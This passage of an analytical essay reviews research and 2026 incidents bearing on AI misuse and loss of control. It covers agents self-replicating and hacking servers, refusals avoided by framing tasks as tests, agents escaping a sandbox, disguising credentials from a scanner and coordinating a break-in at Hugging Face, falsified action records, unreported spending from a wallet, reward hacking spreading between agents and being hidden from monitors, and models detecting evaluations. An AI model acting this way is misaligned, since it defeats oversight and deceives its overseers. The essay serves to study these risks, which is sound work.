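The agents had to plan the work themselves and install missing software, but the researchers supplied the second machine, a powerful graphics processor and the login details. Nobody tried to stop the agents. The experiment therefore shows that they could copy themselves onto a computer they already had permission to use, which is only part of what a spreading agent would need.

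Pan and colleagues also tested one model in harder situations. In a single run, they told it to "prevent your process from being killed", and it set up another program to restart it whenever somebody shut it down. In another scenario, they asked the agent to keep the system running during an upgrade that would replace it, and it copied itself to a new server without being told to. The upgrade notice may have prompted this, since it gave the risk of self-replication as the reason for shutting down the old system. These results are weak evidence that agents want to survive, because both instructions asked for continued operation. But for misuse, it matters little whether the agent wants to survive, because the user can instruct it to.

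A year later, agents could also break into the second machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find a flaw in a website, use it to get login details, and install a working AI model and its supporting software on the server. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own files, which their makers keep private, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead.

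| Model | Runs that produced a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, but its refusals were inconsistent, and the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a contest or a safety test. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

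Air and colleagues point out that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. But if every copy made another each hour, one agent would become more than a trillion in 40 hours, far more than the number of computers in the world, so something other than copying time must limit the spread. The researchers think the main obstacle is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors. In their tests, they gave the agents the address of each target, and every target had a single easy flaw and no other defences. They therefore measured how well an agent can copy itself under favourable conditions, but they did not measure the growth model's d, or its b on the open internet.

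Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because Pan's study conflicted with a study of separate replication skills. Neither showed an agent sustaining itself against realistic obstacles, such as the need to acquire resources and avoid detection. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. The review covers only studies found by August 2025, so it leaves out Air's experiment, which supplies some of the missing evidence. Other evidence may remain unavailable because researchers can't responsibly release a spreading agent on the internet to see whether anyone can stop it.

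### Agents that pay for themselves

An agent that steals computing power risks losing it when the owner notices. It could instead rent computers and pay for them with money it earns. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running this way without human help. They describe four levels of independence:

- **Level 1:** A person supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can stop it by withdrawing them.
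- **Level 2:** The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on a particular host that can shut it down.
- **Level 3:** The agent rents other machines and starts copies on them, so it survives the loss of any one host.
- **Level 4:** The agent also changes its methods and code when its old ones stop working.

An agent can reach level 2 only if its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including computing, outside services, transaction fees and failed attempts. To reach level 3, it must start copies faster than others take them down, the same threshold as in the growth model.

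Qu and colleagues consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. They cite a test based on freelance jobs in which leading agents completed as few as 2.5 percent to a professional standard. Later results suggest that agents have improved but still don't break even. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' experiment took in $825.91 in 77 hours, or about $55 each, which is a rate of about $120 a week. Air's team put the rent for hardware that can run the smaller Qwen models at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week, so the average business couldn't have paid even the lowest rent. An agent that also wanted to set up new copies would have to earn even more.

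A criminal's agent might do better than Andon Labs' agents, because those had to give refunds and couldn't approach strangers. Qu and colleagues expect that even an agent with a harmless purpose could drift into crime if crime paid more. They also note that an agent needs only one profitable niche. As computing gets cheaper, the agent needs to earn less to keep running.

Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies and governments would prevent such agents. They reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence," because an agent can move between companies and countries, and some people will ignore the law. This is a good reply to the claim that no such agent will ever exist, but a weaker argument for ruin, which probably depends on prevalence. A few agents that barely earn their rent would be a nuisance, and their operators might have trouble keeping them running.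 Qu and colleagues answer that rare systems can have large effects, as early malware and networks of hijacked computers did, but societies survived those.

### Moving money and acting irreversibly

An agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, so Qu and colleagues expect it to use cryptocurrency. A common defence is for a bank to freeze an account or reverse a payment, but cryptocurrency networks have no central operator that can do the same, as Marino and Juels (2025) explain in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*. An agent can also publish a smart contract, a program that runs on the network and moves money automatically. In most cases nobody, including its creator, can alter or delete the contract afterwards, so a fraudulent one could keep taking victims' money after the agent was gone.

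Some control remains where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Exchanges can demand identification, companies that hold customers' wallets can block those wallets, and the issuers of some currencies tied to the dollar can freeze funds. Marino and Juels warn that users can avoid many of these controls by choosing lax companies or services that hide where money came from. The controls can still help, as when Binance and its partners froze part of the assets taken in the October 2026 theft. They are more useful against a user who wants to be rich, and so eventually has to spend the money somewhere, than against one who wants mass harm and may never need to collect any.

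Agents can already gain access to money and computing power, but they may be unable to keep what they have. During development at Alibaba, an agent began mining cryptocurrency over hidden network connections without being told to. Another agent mistakenly sent somebody tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and an attacker tricked a third into sending $100,000. An agent that depended on its own funds would have to protect them from thieves, including other agents.

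More agents are also getting tools for moving money. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools that agents can use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. The number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Most of the tools were for software development. Outside finance, Stein found relatively few for high-stakes work, such as navigating drones or managing medication. Downloads show that developers are interested in a tool, but not how often agents use it or for what. A general tool that operates a web browser may also let an agent do much of what the specialised tools can do.

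Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls made by AI agents. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 percent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73 percent appeared to have a human involved. An AI model made these judgements, and it saw each action without the rest of the sequence.

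These figures come mostly from ordinary customers, so they are weak evidence about someone who removes an agent's safeguards to misuse it. Even at the ordinary rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones. A series of reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. For example, an agent could cancel each of ten orders for laboratory equipment before delivery, but it couldn't undo what somebody did with the equipment afterward.

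### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

An agent needs people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Qu and colleagues mention an online platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and worry that an agent could recruit helpers for crimes. But hiring somebody for an errand is far from organising an attack that threatens humanity. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is a rough comparison, because it was wealthy, had many committed members and wanted destruction on a huge scale.

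Aum worked on both biological and chemical weapons. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological programme as the most extensive by any known non-state group and concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect. The biological programme still failed. On 20 March 1995 the sect released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Aum could change methods much as an agent with a broad goal can, but the attack fell far short of the sect's aims.

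Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study that drew on interviews with members of the sect. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that suitably trained chemists could largely follow a recipe, while growing bacteria required a "hands-on feel", which explained part of the difference between the sect's two programmes. AI could ease this limit by explaining why an attempt had failed. It would have more trouble replacing practical skill, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work and describe the results accurately.

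At least for tasks on a computer, an agent would also find it easier than Aum did to get loyal workers, because it can start another copy of itself instead of recruiting and keeping members. For physical work, the agent could hire people who each knew only a small part of the plan, as in Krook's pyramid scheme. But any of them might become suspicious and report the agent. With 50 people who each have a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent.

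The police stopped Aum by arresting its leaders and raiding its buildings. If an agent had copies in many countries, the police would have no leader to arrest, and arresting the user might not stop the copies. AI could therefore remove the limit that policing placed on Aum, but only if the copies stayed above the threshold for growth. AI would not make a poison like sarin multiply, so an attack a thousand times larger would still require far more material and many more places to release it. A harm that spreads by itself, such as a contagious disease, has no such limit, so Aum's failure with biological weapons is less reassuring than its limited success with chemical ones.

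NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that few cases of this kind exist, so one sect's experience can't establish a general rule. Still, money, persistence and a willingness to switch methods were not enough for the sect in the 1990s. Anyone who thinks they will be enough for an AI agent needs to explain which of the remaining obstacles it would overcome, and how.

### Defenders who also have AI

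A common objection to Bengio's argument is that by the time somebody could misuse a superhuman agent, banks, governments, laboratories and security companies would have advanced AI too. If 14,000 copies of a misused agent faced a million similar agents working for defenders, the defending agents would outnumber them by about 70 to one. The defenders could also work openly, share information and ask a court to have a computer disconnected, while the misused agent would have to hide.

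Having more agents helps less if attack is easier than defence. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, a certain attack requires 50 points, reliable defence against it requires 80, and the defenders' models are always 10 points ahead of the attackers'. When the attackers reach 50, the defenders have only 60 and need another two years to reach 80. They would need a lead of three years instead of one to close this gap. Rescorla raises a similar concern about the time defenders need to patch software.

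Defenders may also be more careful than misusers. A hospital can't let an agent rewrite its systems overnight without testing the result, and a government may forbid a defensive measure that invades people's privacy. A misuser can ignore both concerns. If people can't make advanced AI reliable, they may not trust defensive agents with enough freedom to be useful. But then the danger would extend well beyond misuse, because ordinary users' agents would be unreliable too.

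The objection is weakest when a single success is enough to cause ruin. If an agent makes 1,000 independent attempts and each has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent, defenders would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 1 in 100,000. They could do so with five independent layers of protection that each stop 90 percent of attempts. But the layers might not be independent. If the same AI model ran all five, a trick that worked against one might work against the others.

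The calculation also overstates the attacker's chances. A serious attempt at mass harm takes time and resources, so an agent might make only a few before defenders noticed. Defenders could learn from each failure what to look for and make the next attempt less likely to succeed. Aum's persistence shows that some people will try again after failing, but the sect ran out of time long before a thousandth attempt.

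The argument that one success is enough applies more directly to one of the two standard examples of a broad goal than to the other. An agent told to destroy humanity might need to succeed only once. An agent told to make its user as rich as possible has to keep succeeding in an economy where others also use capable agents, and it needs that economy to survive for the money to be worth anything. It could still do enormous damage, but Tarsney's results give less reason to expect it to seek total power among many strong rivals.

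### Users who already have power

The misuser considered so far has few resources, so their agent must grow before it can threaten everyone. The leader of a government or a large AI company could also give an agent a broad goal, such as "keep me in power by any means", but can skip that stage. Such a leader already has money, computers, staff and legal authority, and may control the AI systems other people would rely on for defence.

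Someone who seizes power has traditionally needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and any of them might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. As a simple illustration, suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of going along. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1 percent. If AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance that the remaining five all obey is about 33 percent.

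The report identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone who helps build a model could give it a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while other organisations, including the armed forces, adopted the model. A small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover or develop weapons before anyone else had comparable help.

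The second of these dangers undermines the objection that defenders will have AI too. If an army and the agencies that oversee it all use models with the same hidden loyalty, adding defensive agents strengthens the coup. The third takes away the defenders' AI. Neither danger requires an agent to copy itself across the internet or earn the money to keep itself running, so agents' weak results on those tasks should reassure us little.

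This route requires an AI good enough to replace people in important jobs, and current agents that lose money running small businesses are probably far from being able to run a ministry. The AI also has to obey reliably, because a leader who hands an army to an unpredictable system may lose control of the army. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observed that progress in making AI obedient could therefore increase this danger while reducing others.

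A coup might also be reversible, since many dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, officials changed sides or the ruler died. But AI soldiers and officials might never change sides, and a ruler could instruct them to serve a chosen successor. A government that lasted because nobody could resist it would count as ruin in the sense used here even if most people survived, because they could no longer correct the mistake.

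## Whether early failures teach enough in time

People will almost certainly misuse weak AI agents before anyone can misuse strong ones. Gradualists infer that society will first meet each danger in a small, survivable form and can use these early incidents to correct a whole class of failures instead of one case at a time. According to the fourth premise, however, society will not learn enough from early failures in time. In 2026, agents broke rules often enough to allow a partial test of the two views, although in the best-documented cases no user had asked for harm.

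### Why gradualists expect small failures first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the case for step-by-step correction in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They imagine a robot told to "get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible". If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations make a system prove itself in minor jobs before giving it control of anything important, so a system without common sense fails early, while it can do little damage.

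A system might also behave well in minor jobs so that it is given important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

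They also point to industries that learned from failure. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise, which had a worse record, lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media went less well. People can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, but researchers still dispute which social harms come from recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

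The argument about minor jobs depends on the employer being cautious, and someone misusing AI may not be. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology. Their argument about misuse rests instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover. Their precedent is the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Attackers were briefly far ahead, but defenders caught up through better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws.

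In that history, people survived a painful start and learned from it. It is weaker evidence of how much time they will have with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. Defenders may have only those months to apply what they learn from a new model before a misuser can obtain something similar.

### Learning by releasing models

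*How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI therefore treated early models with outsized caution and at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of systems, each more useful than the last, and practises "iterative deployment", in which it releases a model, observes how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. The statement calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

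Critics doubted that this was cautious enough. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the statement subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argued that the company's plan for preventing superintelligence from killing everyone relied on assumptions it had not proved. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, had promised to change course significantly if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. To keep that promise, the company would have to recognise that the balance had shifted before a serious harm made it obvious.

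The method has worked at least once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not revealed. In one case, researchers told it to post its results only on Slack, a chat service, but the task's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, a restricted computing environment, and posted them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

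OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long jobs, and it added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious evasion. The repair covered more than the original failures, which is what gradualists predict.

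In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the pause and the disclosure but objected that such repairs reduce incidents in practice without necessarily changing a model's tendency to get around its restrictions whenever it can. If that tendency remains, the model could start evading them again once it could defeat the monitor.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected suspicious activity on the company's network to a break-in at Hugging Face.

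### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble back to May. Agents in training, which were supposed to work separately and offline, began leaving one another messages in an internal system for distributing software. They also used that system to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the next problem did not understand the significance of what the team had seen.

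By 4 July, the agents' activity had made the system crash. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system. The rebuild also happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing how well models can exploit security flaws. On 8 July, the day it finished rebuilding, agents set up a new message board using a different technique and got back onto the internet. This is the pattern Arbital describes, in which an AI replaces a blocked method with a close substitute.

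Between 10 and 12 July, agents used exposed login details and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check their method. Some agents called the attack unethical and left.

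Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and had set the goal the agents were pursuing. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), a former Justice Department official said nothing indicated that anyone had directed the agents to enter another network. The incident therefore shows agents pursuing a goal by forbidden means, not misuse. However, a misuser could also deliberately remove a similar agent's safeguards and give it a worse goal.

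Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected it that week and analysed it largely with its own AI. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July and disclosed its responsibility two days later. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied such monitoring to these tests. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

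OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold. The agents had first begun leaving messages during this kind of training. When the company repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is strong evidence that a developer can reduce the danger in its own products, but it gives little reassurance about someone who misuses an open-weight model without those controls.

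80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to ban superintelligence among the early responses outside the company. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was less confident that there would be time to learn more. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, which supports her concern. The falsifications were small, but people can't learn much from a failure if the agent that caused it also controls the evidence.

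### Failures that came to light late

A smaller incident took much longer to find. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that on 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. Nobody had given it a funded wallet or permission to spend anything. After failing to get free tokens, it checked 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases, which work like passwords, were public, and spent tokens from one. The model reasoned that this was allowed because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report.

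OpenAI discovered this on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs. It has since added protections to keep models offline during similar tests and expanded its monitoring. The incident stayed hidden partly because the loss was trivial, and a victim who loses almost nothing is unlikely to complain. Gradualists want failures to be small enough for people to survive, but the smallest failures are also the easiest to miss.

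Companies may also keep failures to themselves, which limits what other companies can learn from them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had targeted a wiki until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. But after the Hugging Face disclosure, Tucker reports, Anthropic said its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, and Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents.

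Even when models improve gradually, how much such delays matter depends on the rate of improvement. Suppose an agent could cause ruin only if it were eight times as capable as the one that caused the first visible failure. If capability doubles every four months, people have a year between the two. If they take three months to discover the failure and three to repair it, they have six months to spare. If AI speeds up research and capability doubles every two months, the whole interval is six months, and they finish the repair just as the dangerous agent arrives, with no margin for error.

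### A large improvement and a doubt about it

Some repairs have produced large measured improvements. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 3.3 percent. The newer Mythos was also better at finding software flaws, so Anthropic apparently did not lower the rate by making the model less capable.

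Even the lower rate adds up over a long job. If a job gives a model ten independent opportunities to use something from outside the sandbox, the newer model would do so at least once in about 27 percent of jobs, and the older one in 99 percent.

The larger doubt is whether the test reflects ordinary behaviour. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

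A model that suspects a test 96 percent of the time might break the rules in 2 percent of those cases, but in 30 percent of the cases where it suspects nothing. Its overall rate would be 0.96 × 2 + 0.04 × 30, or about 3.1 percent. A model with a low overall rate could therefore behave nearly as badly as the old Mythos whenever it suspects no test. The 2 and 30 percent are invented, and Mythos 5.2 may behave just as well when it suspects nothing. But the score alone can't show whether it does, or what it would do for a user who told it to leave the sandbox.

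### How one agent's cheating spreads to others

Even when people catch a failure, other agents may already have learned from it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents either handed in a correct solution and accepted the failed test, or pointed out that the test was wrong. Cheating agents wrote code to produce the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. In most of the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, often marked "accepted"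 or "rejected".

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The main result is still striking because the agents all had the same rule and most used the same model. Seeing an accepted cheat may have suggested to agents that cheating was permitted, and it also showed them a method that worked. Vaid found evidence for both explanations. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, but many also copied cheats recorded as rejected.

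The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Catching and rejecting a cheat would normally count as a successful correction, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated, because the rejected code stayed in the record. Software patches have a similar problem, since attackers can study them to find the original flaw. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

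Warnings prevented much more cheating when they came early. When a record without labels contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to 2 after two warnings. But when the warning came after the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated.

Other results are more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did. Cheating also spread little beyond the conversation in which it began. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.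 In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Starting afresh may therefore work better than rejecting bad work but leaving it where other agents can see it.

The study covers only programming problems with a faulty test. About four fifths of the agents ran on one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The study shows how failures can spread among agents that share their work, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

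Training can also teach models to hide a failure. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to penalise models when their written reasoning revealed reward hacking. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. This is at least one experimental example of Wentworth's worry that people can hide a problem while appearing to fix it.

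### The argument that fixes make the first disaster worse

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that a fix that works for a while may do more harm than good. It compares this to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving her the chalk would be wrong, because she would fall from a greater height.

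Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. As one possible definition, they suggest an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

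It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle because they know most readers will find the conclusion repugnant and want to reject a premise. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions, such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Weakening the first premise helps less than one might expect. Suppose that without safety measures a weak AI system would fail and kill 10,000 people, and that with them any failure would come later, from a stronger system, and kill 10 million. If the measures have a probability q of preventing failure altogether, the expected number of deaths with them is (1 − q) × 10 million, which is below 10,000 only if q is more than 99.9 percent.

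Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists believe safety can improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. Even if safety and danger stay balanced on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough. They give similar answers to people who hope to limit the damage after a failure, but they don't object to ordinary measures of that kind, such as developing an antiviral against an expected infection. They also accept that it could be a great idea to fix handles to the cliff for the climber to grab as she falls.

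The third kind of reply concerns what happens after the first failure. One version is that people learn more from more serious failures. A climber might learn little from a four-foot fall but may change her methods after breaking her ankle. The philosophers respond that their argument applies again to the next climb, and that organisations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit that they can't decisively refute someone who thinks one serious failure would end all climbing for good.

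Another version concerns disasters that will happen anyway. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town and then a city, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first attack will then be the larger one on the town. The philosophers agree, but they answer that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that the village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself.

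An early failure can prevent a worse one, as gradualists believe, only if people learn from the village. Otherwise, it just adds 10,000 deaths to the 10 million that follow. The case against safety measures therefore depends on people learning a lot from small disasters, which conflicts with the reply that organisations learn too slowly.

The events of 2026 suggest that a small failure delays the development of stronger AI but doesn't end it. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, but by the end of November Andon Labs was testing the company's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The argument is more persuasive against fixes that remove the visible failures of weak systems and so encourage people to build and trust stronger ones.

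### What people can learn before the first critical attempt

Christiano accepts that alignment must succeed on the first critical attempt, meaning that safeguards have to work the first time an AI system could cause ruin if they failed. He rejects another claim that is easily confused with this one, that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures before then.

The evidence from 2026 counts strongly against the second claim. By studying agents far too weak to cause ruin, researchers learned that impossible tasks encourage cheating, that monitoring actions one at a time misses dangerous sequences, and that early warnings can stop cheating from spreading. They could also test some of the resulting fixes.

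None of this evidence can show that the first critical attempt will go well, because nobody has yet made one. Small losses in reliability would matter a great deal. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of a weak agent's harmful actions but only 90 percent of a stronger agent's lets through ten times as large a share. Developers can look for such a decline by testing the same safeguard on increasingly capable models, but they must always extrapolate to a model more capable than any they have tested.

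Misuse makes that step harder to control. A developer that doubts its safeguards can postpone a training run, as OpenAI did. But when anyone can download a model, the person giving the instruction decides when the critical attempt happens. That person can also practise in private, as the attackers in the Go experiments did, and learn from failures that defenders never see.

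## Defences that do not depend on foreseeing the method

Someone who misuses a downloaded model in private can keep a new method secret until it works. Defenders therefore need protections that work against methods they have not foreseen. Several exist, but most also restrict honest users, and some work only while a company controls the model.

### Harm built from innocent steps

Developers designed many of today's safeguards for chatbots, where the danger usually lies in a single request. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice deal with agents. The Act contains few rules on malicious use. The Code is voluntary but asks more of companies whose general-purpose models could do serious harm across the EU. A company that follows it must assess the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control,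 and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also test how its model behaves as an agent with tools, and restrict or withhold the model if the risks are unacceptable.

Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Code's approach to misuse generally appropriate, but find that many of the usual safeguards fit agents poorly. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, such as one for instructions for making an illegal weapon. They work far less well when harm emerges over many steps or from several agents working together. For example, somebody might hijack an agent that gives advice about money or health. Each answer would still look helpful, but the agent would gradually change what the user believes by emphasising certain facts and exploiting moments of vulnerability.

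Checking each step separately can miss misuse that checking the whole sequence would catch. Suppose one in 1,000 agents that set up businesses is running a fraud. One of these agents takes ten steps, such as buying a mailing list, that are each twice as likely in a fraud as in an honest business. After one such step, the chance that the agent is running a fraud is only 0.2 percent, so a sensible filter would let it continue. If the steps are independent evidence, the odds double each time, and after all ten the chance is about 51 percent.

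A company that stopped every agent at that point would still be wrong about half the time. It would also need to connect all ten steps. If the user spread them over ten accounts, each account would look almost certainly innocent. The monitor that OpenAI added in 2026 reviews whole sequences, but only on systems OpenAI controls.

The Act also places fairly light duties on whoever deploys an agent, even though that person chooses its tools and permissions. Gardhouse and colleagues find this concerning even for ordinary failures. In misuse, the deployer may intend the harm, so someone else has to impose the limits.

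### Judging the goal and the means

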